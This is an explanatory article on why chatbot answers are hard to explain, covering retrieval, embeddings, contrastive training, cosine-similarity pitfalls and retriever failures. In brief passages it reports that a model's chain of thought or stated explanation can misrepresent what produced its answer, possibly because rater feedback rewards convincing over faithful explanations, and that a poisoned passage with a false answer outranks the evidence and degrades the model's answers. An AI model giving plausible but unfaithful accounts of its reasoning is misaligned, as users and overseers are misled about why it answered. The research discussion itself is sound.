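# Why users cannot explain chatbot answers: learned text similarity and explanations without a theory

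## What happens between a question and a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train on a vast body of text to predict how a given text continues. Many companies also run their own chatbots over internal documents. Before the model writes anything, the system may search those documents, or the web, for passages that resemble the question. Many systems measure resemblance by using a second neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and a formula to compare the lists.

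People often ask a chatbot why it gave a particular answer. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* gives the usual reason, which is that users want to know when to trust the output. The same model generates the explanation in the same way it generated the answer. To judge what the explanation is worth, users need to know something about what happened before the answer appeared.

### From the question to a few passages

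Suppose a company has loaded its staff handbook, contract terms and some old newsletters into a chatbot, and an employee asks it, "Does unused leave carry over to next year?"

Well before the question arrives, software cuts these documents into chunks, which are passages of a few sentences to a few pages. Somebody chooses the chunk size. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. The overlap lowers the risk of cutting a rule in half.

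An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text. The model is a neural network trained so that related texts get nearby vectors. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives the vector length as 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller model and 3,072 for its larger one. Training sets all of these numbers, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any of them.

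When the employee's question comes in, the same model embeds it too, and the system scores every chunk by how closely its vector lines up with the question's. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 in advance, so their dot product is already the cosine.

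With two numbers per text instead of thousands, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose the leave question has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and the store holds four chunks:

| Chunk (invented) | Embedding (invented) | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, section 7: staff may carry up to five days of annual leave into the next year, to be taken by 31 March | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
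| Newsletter, 2022: because of the office move, staff can roll over ten days of holiday this year | (0, 5) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Contract terms: section 7 does not apply to staff on fixed-term contracts | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Handbook, section 12: parking permits expire in December | (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 |

The retriever is the part of the system that ranks chunks and passes on the best ones. The company in the example has set its retriever to pass on two. It selects the handbook rule and the newsletter and leaves out the sentence about fixed-term contracts, even though that sentence determines the answer for some employees.

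Embeddings can match texts that have no words in common. In an OpenAI example, the query is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on shared words but 65% on cosine similarity, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on cosine similarity. An employee who writes "unused leave" can therefore find a newsletter that uses the word "holiday" instead.

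Products add steps to this process. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* describes a tool that is scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. The tool rewrites the user's question, breaks complicated questions into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search, and re-ranks the results before passing up to 20 chunks to the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height", so the search may compare the documents with text that the user never typed and never sees.

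### From the passages to the answer

The system puts the two best-matching chunks and the employee's question into a single prompt, often with an instruction such as to say so if the answer is missing. The language model then generates a response by continuing the prompt. Lewis and colleagues named this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google documents the same steps for the file search tool of its Gemini models, from chunking and embedding to giving the model the retrieved passages as context.

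The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of each possible next token yᵢ given the question x, a retrieved passage z and the answer so far, which Lewis and colleagues write as p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁). The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. The answer to the leave question might be, "Yes. You can carry over up to five days, and you must take them by 31 March."

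The retrieved passage and the parameters learned in training both shift the probabilities of the next token. The model never looks up the rule and copies it, as a database would. Lewis and colleagues could see the balance between these two sources change, because their original system weighed several passages separately and they could track how much each one counted at each token. When the system generated a quiz clue that mentioned two novels, one passage had the most weight at the start of *The Sun Also Rises* and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, which suggested that the model could finish the title without help from any passage. The system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in a standard set (Natural Questions) for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

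The language model itself also uses learned similarity, in a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, around this mechanism. The network uses learned matrices to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the current position's query with each earlier token's key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Attention's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

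Suppose the answer has reached the words "up to", and only three earlier tokens matter: "five" from the handbook, "ten" from the newsletter, and "leave". Let their dot products be 16, 8 and 0. Vaswani and colleagues used query and key vectors of 64 numbers, so the divisor is 8, the square root of 64, and the scores become 2, 1 and 0. The weighting function (softmax) raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In this invented case, "five" contributes most to what comes next, but "ten" also contributes.

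The retriever and attention both compare learned vectors using dot products, but the retriever's comparisons are easier to inspect. It produces one score per chunk, and a developer can print the list. Attention runs several comparisons in parallel at every token in every layer. The 2017 design had eight per attention layer and stacked its layers six deep, and current models are far larger, so no single attention weight is the reason for "five".

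Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Scientific American traces the term to a 2022 Google study in which researchers prompted models with worked solutions. A model given no worked solution answered 27 when asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six. When given one, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached nine. Newer models write out their steps without being shown a worked solution. For the leave question, a model might write that the newsletter covered only 2022, so the handbook limit still applies. The model generates its answer partly from this text, so the text can change the answer, but it can also give an incorrect account of what changed it.

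### Answers with no search, and answers with many

The leave example includes one search, but many real exchanges include none. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found web searches in about 6% of the exchanges on ChatGPT and about 3% on Claude, with the other two in between. The donors may not be typical users, and the share is rising on all four platforms. Still, most of these answers did not come from a web page, so a user who asks which page one came from is asking about a page that does not exist.

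Whether a chatbot runs a search depends heavily on the model. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the companies' programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Hidden instructions also affect searching. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478.

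When current assistants search, they often do so repeatedly. In *agentic search*, the model alternates between reasoning and searching. *SearchSkill* (2026) describes a model that, at each step, looks at all earlier queries and results and chooses either to issue another query or to answer and stop. In the donated conversations, prompts that led to a search produced an average of 1.8 queries on Claude and 4.6 on Grok, and later queries increasingly reused words from earlier results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside programs had sent to an open research tool. Of the sessions with more than one step, over 90% had at most ten steps.

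Repeated searches make an answer harder to explain. A passage may appear in the answer because of a query that the model wrote based on a page it found two queries earlier.

### What a user may mean by "why"

Back at the company, the employee reads "up to five days" and types: "Why?" That word can ask for at least three different things.

A user may want to know why the system chose these passages. The retriever scored the handbook chunk 0.96 and the newsletter 0.80, both above the cut-off. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of question in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, including why a system leaves a particular document out. They point out that a similarity score combines several things, including relatedness, relevance and word overlap. If an employee asks why the fixed-term clause was left out, "because it scored 0.60" is accurate but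 nearly useless, because the score doesn't separate these things.

The user may be asking *why the model said this*. The true answer is then a causal account of the computation that turned the prompt into those tokens. The handbook chunk may have been decisive, or perhaps the model would have written "five days" without it, because that figure is common in the leave policies it was trained on.

Or the employee may be asking *why the claim is true*, which is probably what most employees want to know. The reason is in the company's rules, outside the chatbot. Section 7 is in force and covers this person. Someone in the personnel department could explain this without knowing what an embedding is. A complete record of the scores and attention weights would not let an engineer explain it, because the record doesn't show whether the company changed its policy last month.

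These questions can have different answers for the same chatbot response. If the employee is on a fixed-term contract, the retriever worked as designed and the model followed the handbook chunk, but the claim is false for them. A chatbot's explanation rarely makes clear which of the questions it addresses. For example, "Because section 7 of the handbook allows five days" could answer any of them.

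### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Faithfulness concerns why the model made a claim and has no direct bearing on whether the claim is true.

Suppose the chatbot explains, "I answered five days because section 7 of the handbook sets that limit." This is highly plausible, because the section exists and contains the limit. But if an engineer deletes the handbook chunk from the prompt, runs the question again, and the model still writes "five days", that is good evidence, though not proof, that the figure came from training. If it did, the explanation is unfaithful, even though what it says about the handbook is true.

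An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose the model wrote "five" instead of "ten" mainly because the handbook chunk was closer to the end of the prompt, and it would have written "ten" if the chunks had been swapped. Explaining the answer this way would be faithful, but few employees would find it convincing, since the order of two passages is no reason to believe anything about leave.

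Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. They also show that an unfaithful explanation may help people. If a system highlighted random content words whenever its output was correct and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, users would soon trust the outputs with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would always misrepresent how the system worked.

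Readers therefore cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's computation. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to attention weights, which some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that view. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, could favour convincing explanations of the model's answers over faithful ones. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because raters see the explanation and not the computation.

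"Faithful" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in work on hallucination, the word often means that the output agrees with the text the model was given. The leave answer is faithful to the handbook in that sense, regardless of the process that produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a large network will be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and a given kind of input. A rough account would probably be enough for the employee with five spare days, but the judge needs a much better one.

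## What does a similarity score measure?

The scores in the leave example, 0.96 for the handbook rule and 0 for the parking notice, come from a measure of similarity that an embedding model learns in training. Engineers supply pairs of texts that belong together and a formula for adjusting the network based on those pairs, but they don't write a definition of similarity into the model. To understand what a score means, one has to look at the pairs and the formula.

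### Training on pairs

The standard method is contrastive training, which moves the vectors of two texts from the same pair closer together than those of texts from different pairs. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a report on a Persian retrieval model, includes a simple form of it:

1. A program draws a batch of B pairs, each made up of a question qᵢ and a passage dᵢ that belongs with it.
2. The network turns every text into a vector, and the program scales each vector to length 1.
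3. The program computes the cosine of every question with every passage in the batch. Passage dᵢ is the *positive* for question qᵢ, and the other passages are its *negatives*.
4. The program divides each cosine by a constant, the temperature τ (0.05 for this model), to get scores sᵢⱼ = cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)/τ.
5. From the scores it computes the loss, which is a measure of how badly the network did, and changes the network's parameters slightly to lower it. Then it draws the next batch.

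The loss has the name InfoNCE:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is the same softmax that attention uses. It gives the positive's share of the total for its question, and the loss is 0 when that share is 1.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the leave question has a cosine of 0.8 with its own passage and 0.6 and 0.2 with the other two. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16, 12 and 4. The positive's share is 0.98, and this question adds only about 0.02 to the summed loss. If the 0.8 and the 0.6 were swapped, the share would be 0.02 and the loss about 4. Training would then move the question's vector towards its own passage and away from the passage that scored 0.8.

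The choice of negatives affects what the model learns. For the leave question, a cake recipe is an easy negative and the rule on sick leave is a hard one. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains that easy negatives give a weak learning signal, while hard ones force the model to make finer distinctions. But nobody checks that every negative in a batch is irrelevant, and some may also answer the question. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss used to train Alibaba's embedding models leaves out any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive, on the assumption that it is probably a good match that wasn't labelled. The partly trained model's scores therefore affect which texts count as dissimilar.

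What does the score converge to if training goes well? *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, derives the answer. The exponentiated score becomes proportional to a ratio of two probabilities:

p(d | q) / p(d)

The ratio measures how much more often two texts are paired than they would be by chance. Its numerator is the probability that passage d appears as the partner of question q, and its denominator is the probability of drawing d at random. If a passage makes up one in 100,000 texts in the data but one in 500 of the texts paired with questions about leave, its ratio for those questions is 200. Meaning affects the ratio only by influencing which texts are paired.

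Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, extends this result to search. He compares a search of unseen texts by learned cosine with an ideal search that uses whatever similarity is implicit in the process that generated the positive pairs. With many negatives, lowering the loss moves the learned search towards the ideal one, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of negatives. The guarantee is weak at low temperatures because one of its error terms is log(1 + e^(2/τ)/k), which is about 33 for τ = 0.05 and k = 1,000. For a model like the Persian one, the theorem therefore gives the direction in which training moves the search, but little assurance about how close the finished model gets to the ideal.

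Contrary to an older reading of InfoNCE, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that it is not a valid estimator of mutual information, a general measure of how much one text tells you about another. When they altered the loss to estimate mutual information much more accurately, the resulting representations did no better on later tasks. They conclude that the benefit of contrastive training comes from learning the probability ratios.

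### What counts as a pair

If the score tracks which texts go together, what it measures depends largely on who chose the pairs. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists the pairs used to train one widely used family of models. They include Wikipedia section titles with their passages, web page titles with the page text, Reddit comments with their replies, scientific papers with papers they cite, Stack Exchange questions with their answers, and sentences with their translations.

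These pairs of texts are related in quite different ways. A translation has the same meaning as its original. A Reddit reply has the same topic as the comment but may flatly contradict it. An answer is relevant to its question but need not resemble it. A title usually shares words with its page, so a model that detects shared words will lower its loss, even though nobody set out to reward this. Training combines all of these relations in one loss, and the model's output is a single number, so the score can't separate topic, wording and relevance.

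Opitz and colleagues cite several experiments that show this mixture. In one, models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences depended more on whether the sentences shared participants than on whether they shared a verb. Another compared model scores with human ratings on about 3,000 controlled sentence pairs and found that leading models captured the human pattern poorly. Retrievers also have measurable biases, such as a tendency to overlook the word "not".

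Increasingly, other models write the pairs. For the Qwen3 embedding models, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write queries for existing documents, producing about 150 million pairs. For each document, a retrieval model proposed five kinds of person who might want it. The language model chose one and wrote a query of a given type, length, difficulty and language. To select good pairs for the final stage of training, the team kept about 12 million with a cosine above 0.7. An existing similarity score therefore partly determined what the new model would treat as similar.

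Developers know that "similar" has several senses, and current models offer some control over which one applies. Zhang and colleagues put an instruction defining the task before each query and leave the documents unchanged. According to the model card of *e5 small v2*, a smaller relative of the multilingual models, users should put "query:" before questions and "passage:" before documents when searching, and "query:" before both texts when looking for paraphrases. The same sentence gets a different vector depending on the prefix. This helps because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas a passage can answer a question without the question answering the passage. The instruction narrows down the relation the score is meant to capture, but the score is still a single number.

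### The same predictions with different cosines

Training does not always give the score a definite value, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed for a simple linear model of the kind that recommends films. The data are a table X that records who watched what, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training finds two matrices, A and B, each with a row for each item and k columns. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has watched, and an item's embedding is its row of B. The model predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their embeddings.

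Such models usually include a penalty of strength λ that keeps the numbers small, so that the model doesn't just memorise the table. The penalty has two common forms, in which ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

Penalty on the product: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

When the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, the training objective depends on A and B only through that product. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, rescales each dimension separately but leaves the product unchanged, because (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The predictions and the penalty are therefore the same for every D, so training does not determine how the dimensions are scaled.

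The separate penalties remove this freedom. Suppose one dimension contributes 5 to ‖XA‖² and 5 to ‖B‖², a total of 10. Tripling it in A and dividing it by 3 in B changes the contributions to 45 and about 0.56, so the total rises to 45.6. Training therefore settles on one balance between A and B. Both versions still allow rotations of the whole space, but rotations preserve angles, so they don't change cosines.

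Rescaling embeddings can change the cosine similarity between two passages without changing the model's predictions. In a two-dimensional example, with a question in place of the user and passages in place of the items, two passages have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. A question with embedding (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the original passages. Dividing its first coordinate by 3 gives (2/3, 1), which has the same dot products with the rescaled passages, so the model's predictions are the same.

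The order of search results can change as well. The table adds a third passage, (0, 1), and compares all three with the query:

| Passage before → after | Dot product with query, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| (1, −1) → (3, −1) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) → (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

A retriever that ranks by dot product picks (1, 1) both times. A retriever that ranks by cosine switches to (0, 1).

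Steck and colleagues give more extreme cases. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0, so that each item is similar only to itself. Another choice makes the similarities between users the same as those in the raw table, so what the model learned has no effect on them. They also ran a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity in real data. In it, three reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

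This proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same trouble or worse, because different layers often have different penalties, but they didn't test any. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did a related experiment with two small neural networks that classify images. He multiplied the vectors in one hidden layer of each network by an invertible matrix and the weights of the next layer by its inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the network's predictions stay the same, as they did for every image he checked.

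The cosines between the hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network that read handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one that classified photographs. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so about one neighbour in six was replaced, fewer than the roughly 28% Cain reports. With a harsher matrix, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the overlap fell to about 0.63 and the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the images.

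Algebra guaranteed that the predictions would not change. The experiments add a measure of how far the neighbours can move, for matrices that Cain chose himself. They don't show that ordinary training produces such distortions, and the networks were classifiers trained without cosine similarity.

### Training on the cosine itself

The main reply builds on that last point. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra of Steck and colleagues but blames the problem on training with dot products and then comparing by cosine. If training itself scales every vector to length 1, the freedom to rescale disappears.

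In the small case, suppose (1, 1) is the positive for the query and the other two passages are negatives. With the cosines from the table and a temperature of 0.05, the InfoNCE loss is about 0.00005 before the rescaling and about 1.2 afterwards, because (0, 1) now scores higher than the positive. Training on cosines therefore discourages the rescaling, while training on dot products does not. Some special arrangements of vectors can still be rescaled without this penalty (Bouhsine's proof omits them), but a large and varied collection of texts is very unlikely to form one.

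Scaling vectors to length 1 *after* training doesn't help, as Bouhsine also points out, because training has already fixed some D and the angles reflect it. OpenAI, for example, delivers its embeddings at length 1, but that is no evidence either way. The loss has to use the cosine, as it does for the Persian model and the Qwen3 models. The result of Steck and colleagues therefore doesn't show that the scores of current embedding models are arbitrary.

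Bouhsine presents this as a correction, but Steck and colleagues had already written that cosine similarity itself was not the underlying cause, and training on the cosine was one of the remedies they proposed. He also overstates his case when he writes that the scores of models trained this way reflect genuine semantic relationships. Removing the freedom makes the score well defined, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Steck and colleagues' own model with separate penalties has unique cosines, yet they leave open whether these are the best measure of semantic similarity. A model that learned from Reddit replies also has definite cosines, and they partly measure how likely one text is to be a reply to the other.

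### Why 0.8 in one model is not 0.8 in another

Training on the cosine does not fix the overall level of the scores either. InfoNCE depends only on the differences between the positive's cosine and those of the negatives, so adding 0.1 to all the cosines would leave the loss unchanged. The temperature τ determines how large the differences need to be. With τ = 0.01, a positive whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a negative's is favored over it by odds of about 148 to 1. With τ = 0.05, the same difference gives odds of less than 3 to 1, and reaching 148 to 1 takes a difference of 0.25. A model with a low temperature can therefore reach a low loss even when all its scores are close together.

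The E5 models, for example, mostly produce cosines between 0.7 and 1.0. intfloat, the account that maintains their model card, attributes this to a temperature of 0.01 and adds that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute values. In the online discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, the same developer compares this temperature with the default of 0.05 in the sentence-transformers library and reports that the lower value gave better rankings in preliminary experiments. The developer thus accepted a narrow range of scores to get better search results. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a discussion of a different model, a user asks why unrelated sentences score 0.79 rather than the expected 0, and gets much the same answer.

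This affects any system with a fixed cut-off. The 0.7 cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used to filter their training pairs would let almost everything through on the E5 scale. If a company switches embedding models but keeps its old cut-off, its chatbot may start to receive irrelevant passages, or none at all. If a chatbot told the employee "this passage is an 80% match", the figure would be meaningless without that model's usual range of scores.

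Vectors can also crowd together in a few directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Two texts with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If every text in the collection is given a third coordinate of 3, these vectors become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine rises to 0.9, although the shared coordinate doesn't distinguish either text from the others. In Cain's digit network, the variance of the vectors was over 2,000 times as large along the widest direction as along the narrowest. A standard correction, whitening, rescales the space so that the variance is equal in all directions. Cain recommends it as a common convention for reporting similarities. Whitening makes the scores easier to compare, but equal variance is also a choice, and it may not match what people mean by "similar".

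Scores may not even be comparable within one model. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, an older Google language model, using about 5,400 pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. The team counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine of the two word vectors was above 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on their training data. For the most common words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above the cut-off.

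The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the number of senses each word has. Their explanation is that a common word appears in many contexts, so its vectors spread over a larger region and two uses with the same meaning can end up far apart. In a sample of 39,621 words, the size of the region rose with the word's frequency (a correlation of 0.62). Adding frequency as a simple correction to a formula that predicted human ratings raised the share of variation it explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. These vectors came from BERT's hidden layers, which were not trained for comparison by cosine, so the figures may not carry over to the embedding models that chatbots search with today.

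## Why does the search step pass over the passage that holds the answer?

In the leave example, the retriever left out the clause on fixed-term contracts, which some employees needed. A score that mixes topic, wording and relevance can cause the retriever to miss a passage, for example when the passage is long or spells a name differently from the question. A miss can also have a cause unrelated to meaning. When vectors have a fixed size, the retriever may be unable to return some sets of passages together, whatever the user asks.

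### Same answer, different score

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these effects separately in dense retrievers, which are search systems that compare embeddings. The researchers started from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as triples, such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". They used templates to turn these facts into questions, such as where Einstein was educated. They used only facts stated in a single sentence of the article, so they could move that sentence or change the text around it and still know where the answer was.

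Each test had 250 questions and two passages per question, built to differ in one feature:

| Feature | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with a sentence that names Leonessa's sister city | Opens with a sentence on where Leonessa is |
| Position | Answer sentence comes first | Same sentence comes last |
| Literal match | Calls an architect "Seyhun", as the question does | Calls him "Houshang Seyhoun" |
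| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence followed by more of the article |
| Repetition | Answer sentence and two more that name the subject | Answer sentence and two that don't |

For each question, the researchers subtracted the second passage's score from the first's. They then ran a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (s / √250)

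Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. If a feature had no effect, t would fall outside ±1.97 only 5% of the time. A large t means the difference is consistent, not necessarily large. With 250 questions, an average difference of an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to reach 1.97.

The team tested six retrievers dating from 2021 to 2023: Dragon+, Dragon RoBERTa, RetroMAE, COCO-DR and two versions of Contriever. All of them tended to give higher scores to passages that were short, put the answer first, repeated the subject's name or spelled it as the question did. Repetition had the weakest effect. The average difference for spelling was about one standard deviation for both Dragon+ (t = 16.6) and the version of Contriever trained on labelled web searches (t = 14.4). Embeddings can match "unused leave" with "holiday", but a passage that uses the user's words still has an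 advantage.

The presence of the answer also raised the score in most cases, most clearly for the two Dragon models. The exception was the version of Contriever trained without labelled questions, which tended to score the passage without the answer higher. Retrievers do respond to the answer, then, but often less than to length or position. The abstract's claim that they ignore whether the answer is there is too strong, and the paper's own discussion calls the distinction they make acceptable.

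Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the effect of length to the way a retriever compresses a passage into one vector. Some models average the vectors of all the tokens, and others use the vector of a single marker token to represent the whole text. In both cases, unrelated content dilutes the answer. Suppose the question and the answer sentence both have the vector (1, 0), and each unrelated sentence has the vector (0, 1). The average of the answer sentence and one unrelated sentence has a cosine of 0.71 with the question. With eight unrelated sentences, the cosine falls to 0.12. The vectors of real sentences are rarely at right angles, so the actual drop is smaller.

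The search step's preference for text near the start of a document is harder to explain. In a 2024 paper cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, João Coelho and colleagues found that this preference appears during contrastive training and grows when developers train the model further on labelled searches.

### When several features combine

The hardest test put these effects together. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the two passages were:

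- Passage A (the foil) gives the game's title twice and then the sentence "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release." It does not name the publisher.
- Passage B (the evidence) has four sentences from an article about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then a sentence stating that Ubisoft published the game, then the same four sentences about Isa again.

The six retrievers each scored the passage with the answer higher than the other passage in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs, or one to six pairs. A coin toss would pick it half the time. Two other designs did slightly better. ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one per passage, reached 7.6%. ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 retriever built on a language model and trained for questions that need reasoning, reached 8.0%.

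The researchers designed these pairs to make retrievers fail, and few real articles about a Nigerian town include a passage about a video game. The same retrievers do far better in ordinary searches: on Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million passages, the best of the six placed 75% of the relevant passages in its top ten results. But the effects also occur in real text. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors, using heatmaps that show how much each word adds to the score, and found that 33 involved a long document and 11 involved a mismatch in wording. A handbook's contents page is also rather like the foil, since it is short, repeats the topic and contains no rule.

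The team tested how such a miss affects the final answer by giving passages to two OpenAI models. With the evidence passage, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the foil, both did slightly worse than with no passage, because they sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. The team then inserted a sentence with a false answer into the foil, such as one naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. The six retrievers still scored this poisoned passage above the evidence in at least 98.8% of pairs, and the language models did worse with it than with no passage.

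The abstract reports a 34% drop in performance compared with giving the model no documents. That drop must come from the poisoned passages, since the foils left accuracy close to the no-document level. After an ordinary miss, the model mostly relies on what it learned in training. It may have learned many facts from Wikipedia, but it can only guess a company's leave rules from what other companies do.

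### Newer retrievers and search agents

Most of the retrievers in these tests are small and several years old. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets, using each as its developers supplied it. NV-Embed-v2, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, did best on four of the seven but was slow. SPLADE-v3, a much faster method that matches weighted keywords, came close to it overall and did best on one large set of web searches. GritLM was best at following instructions about what to retrieve. The retrievers also differed in which questions they failed on, so one may easily find a passage that another misses.

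Search agents write their own queries and search repeatedly, so they might recover from a miss. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,200 questions about a collection of about 200,000 scientific papers. Half of the questions had a single paper as the answer and described it by details such as its number of authors, its figures and the references it shares with another paper. The researchers used the same agent throughout (DR Tulu, an open model) and changed only the retriever.

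One of the retrievers was BM25, a 1990s formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another, gte-Qwen, is an embedding model built on a language model. With ten results per search, the agent found the right paper for 81.2% of these questions using BM25, 63.0% using gte-Qwen, and 49.3% using ReasonIR, even though ReasonIR had been the best of the eight on the foil test.

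Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's queries, which were mostly strings of keywords. Keywords suit BM25 but give an embedding model little meaning to work with. The result may not hold for other agents, because the commercial models in the study wrote queries closer to natural phrases, and the team did not test them with the different retrievers. On open-ended questions, which had many relevant papers, gte-Qwen scored slightly higher than BM25 (33.0% against 30.7%) on a measure that gives the most relevant papers double weight.

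Searching more often did not make up for poor searches. When the agents searched the open web for the single-paper questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran 15.6 searches per question and found 38.0% of the papers, while GPT-5 ran 8.8 and found 71.7%. When a language model added keywords and descriptive details to each paper in the collection, results on the single-paper questions improved by 8%.

### Sets of passages that no question can return

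Better training or better queries could in principle fix every miss described so far. But a limit in the geometry of embeddings would apply even to a model that understood every text perfectly.

The four chunks in the leave example show this. Their invented vectors have two numbers each, so they can be placed around a circle. The newsletter is at 90 degrees, the handbook rule at 37, the contract clause at 0 and the parking notice at −37. A search by cosine returns the two chunks whose angles are closest to the question's. These are always neighbours on the circle, so the search can return only four of the six possible pairs. It can never return the newsletter together with the contract clause, because the handbook rule lies between them on one side and the parking notice on the other. An employee who asks whether the 2022 exception covered fixed-term staff needs both of those chunks.

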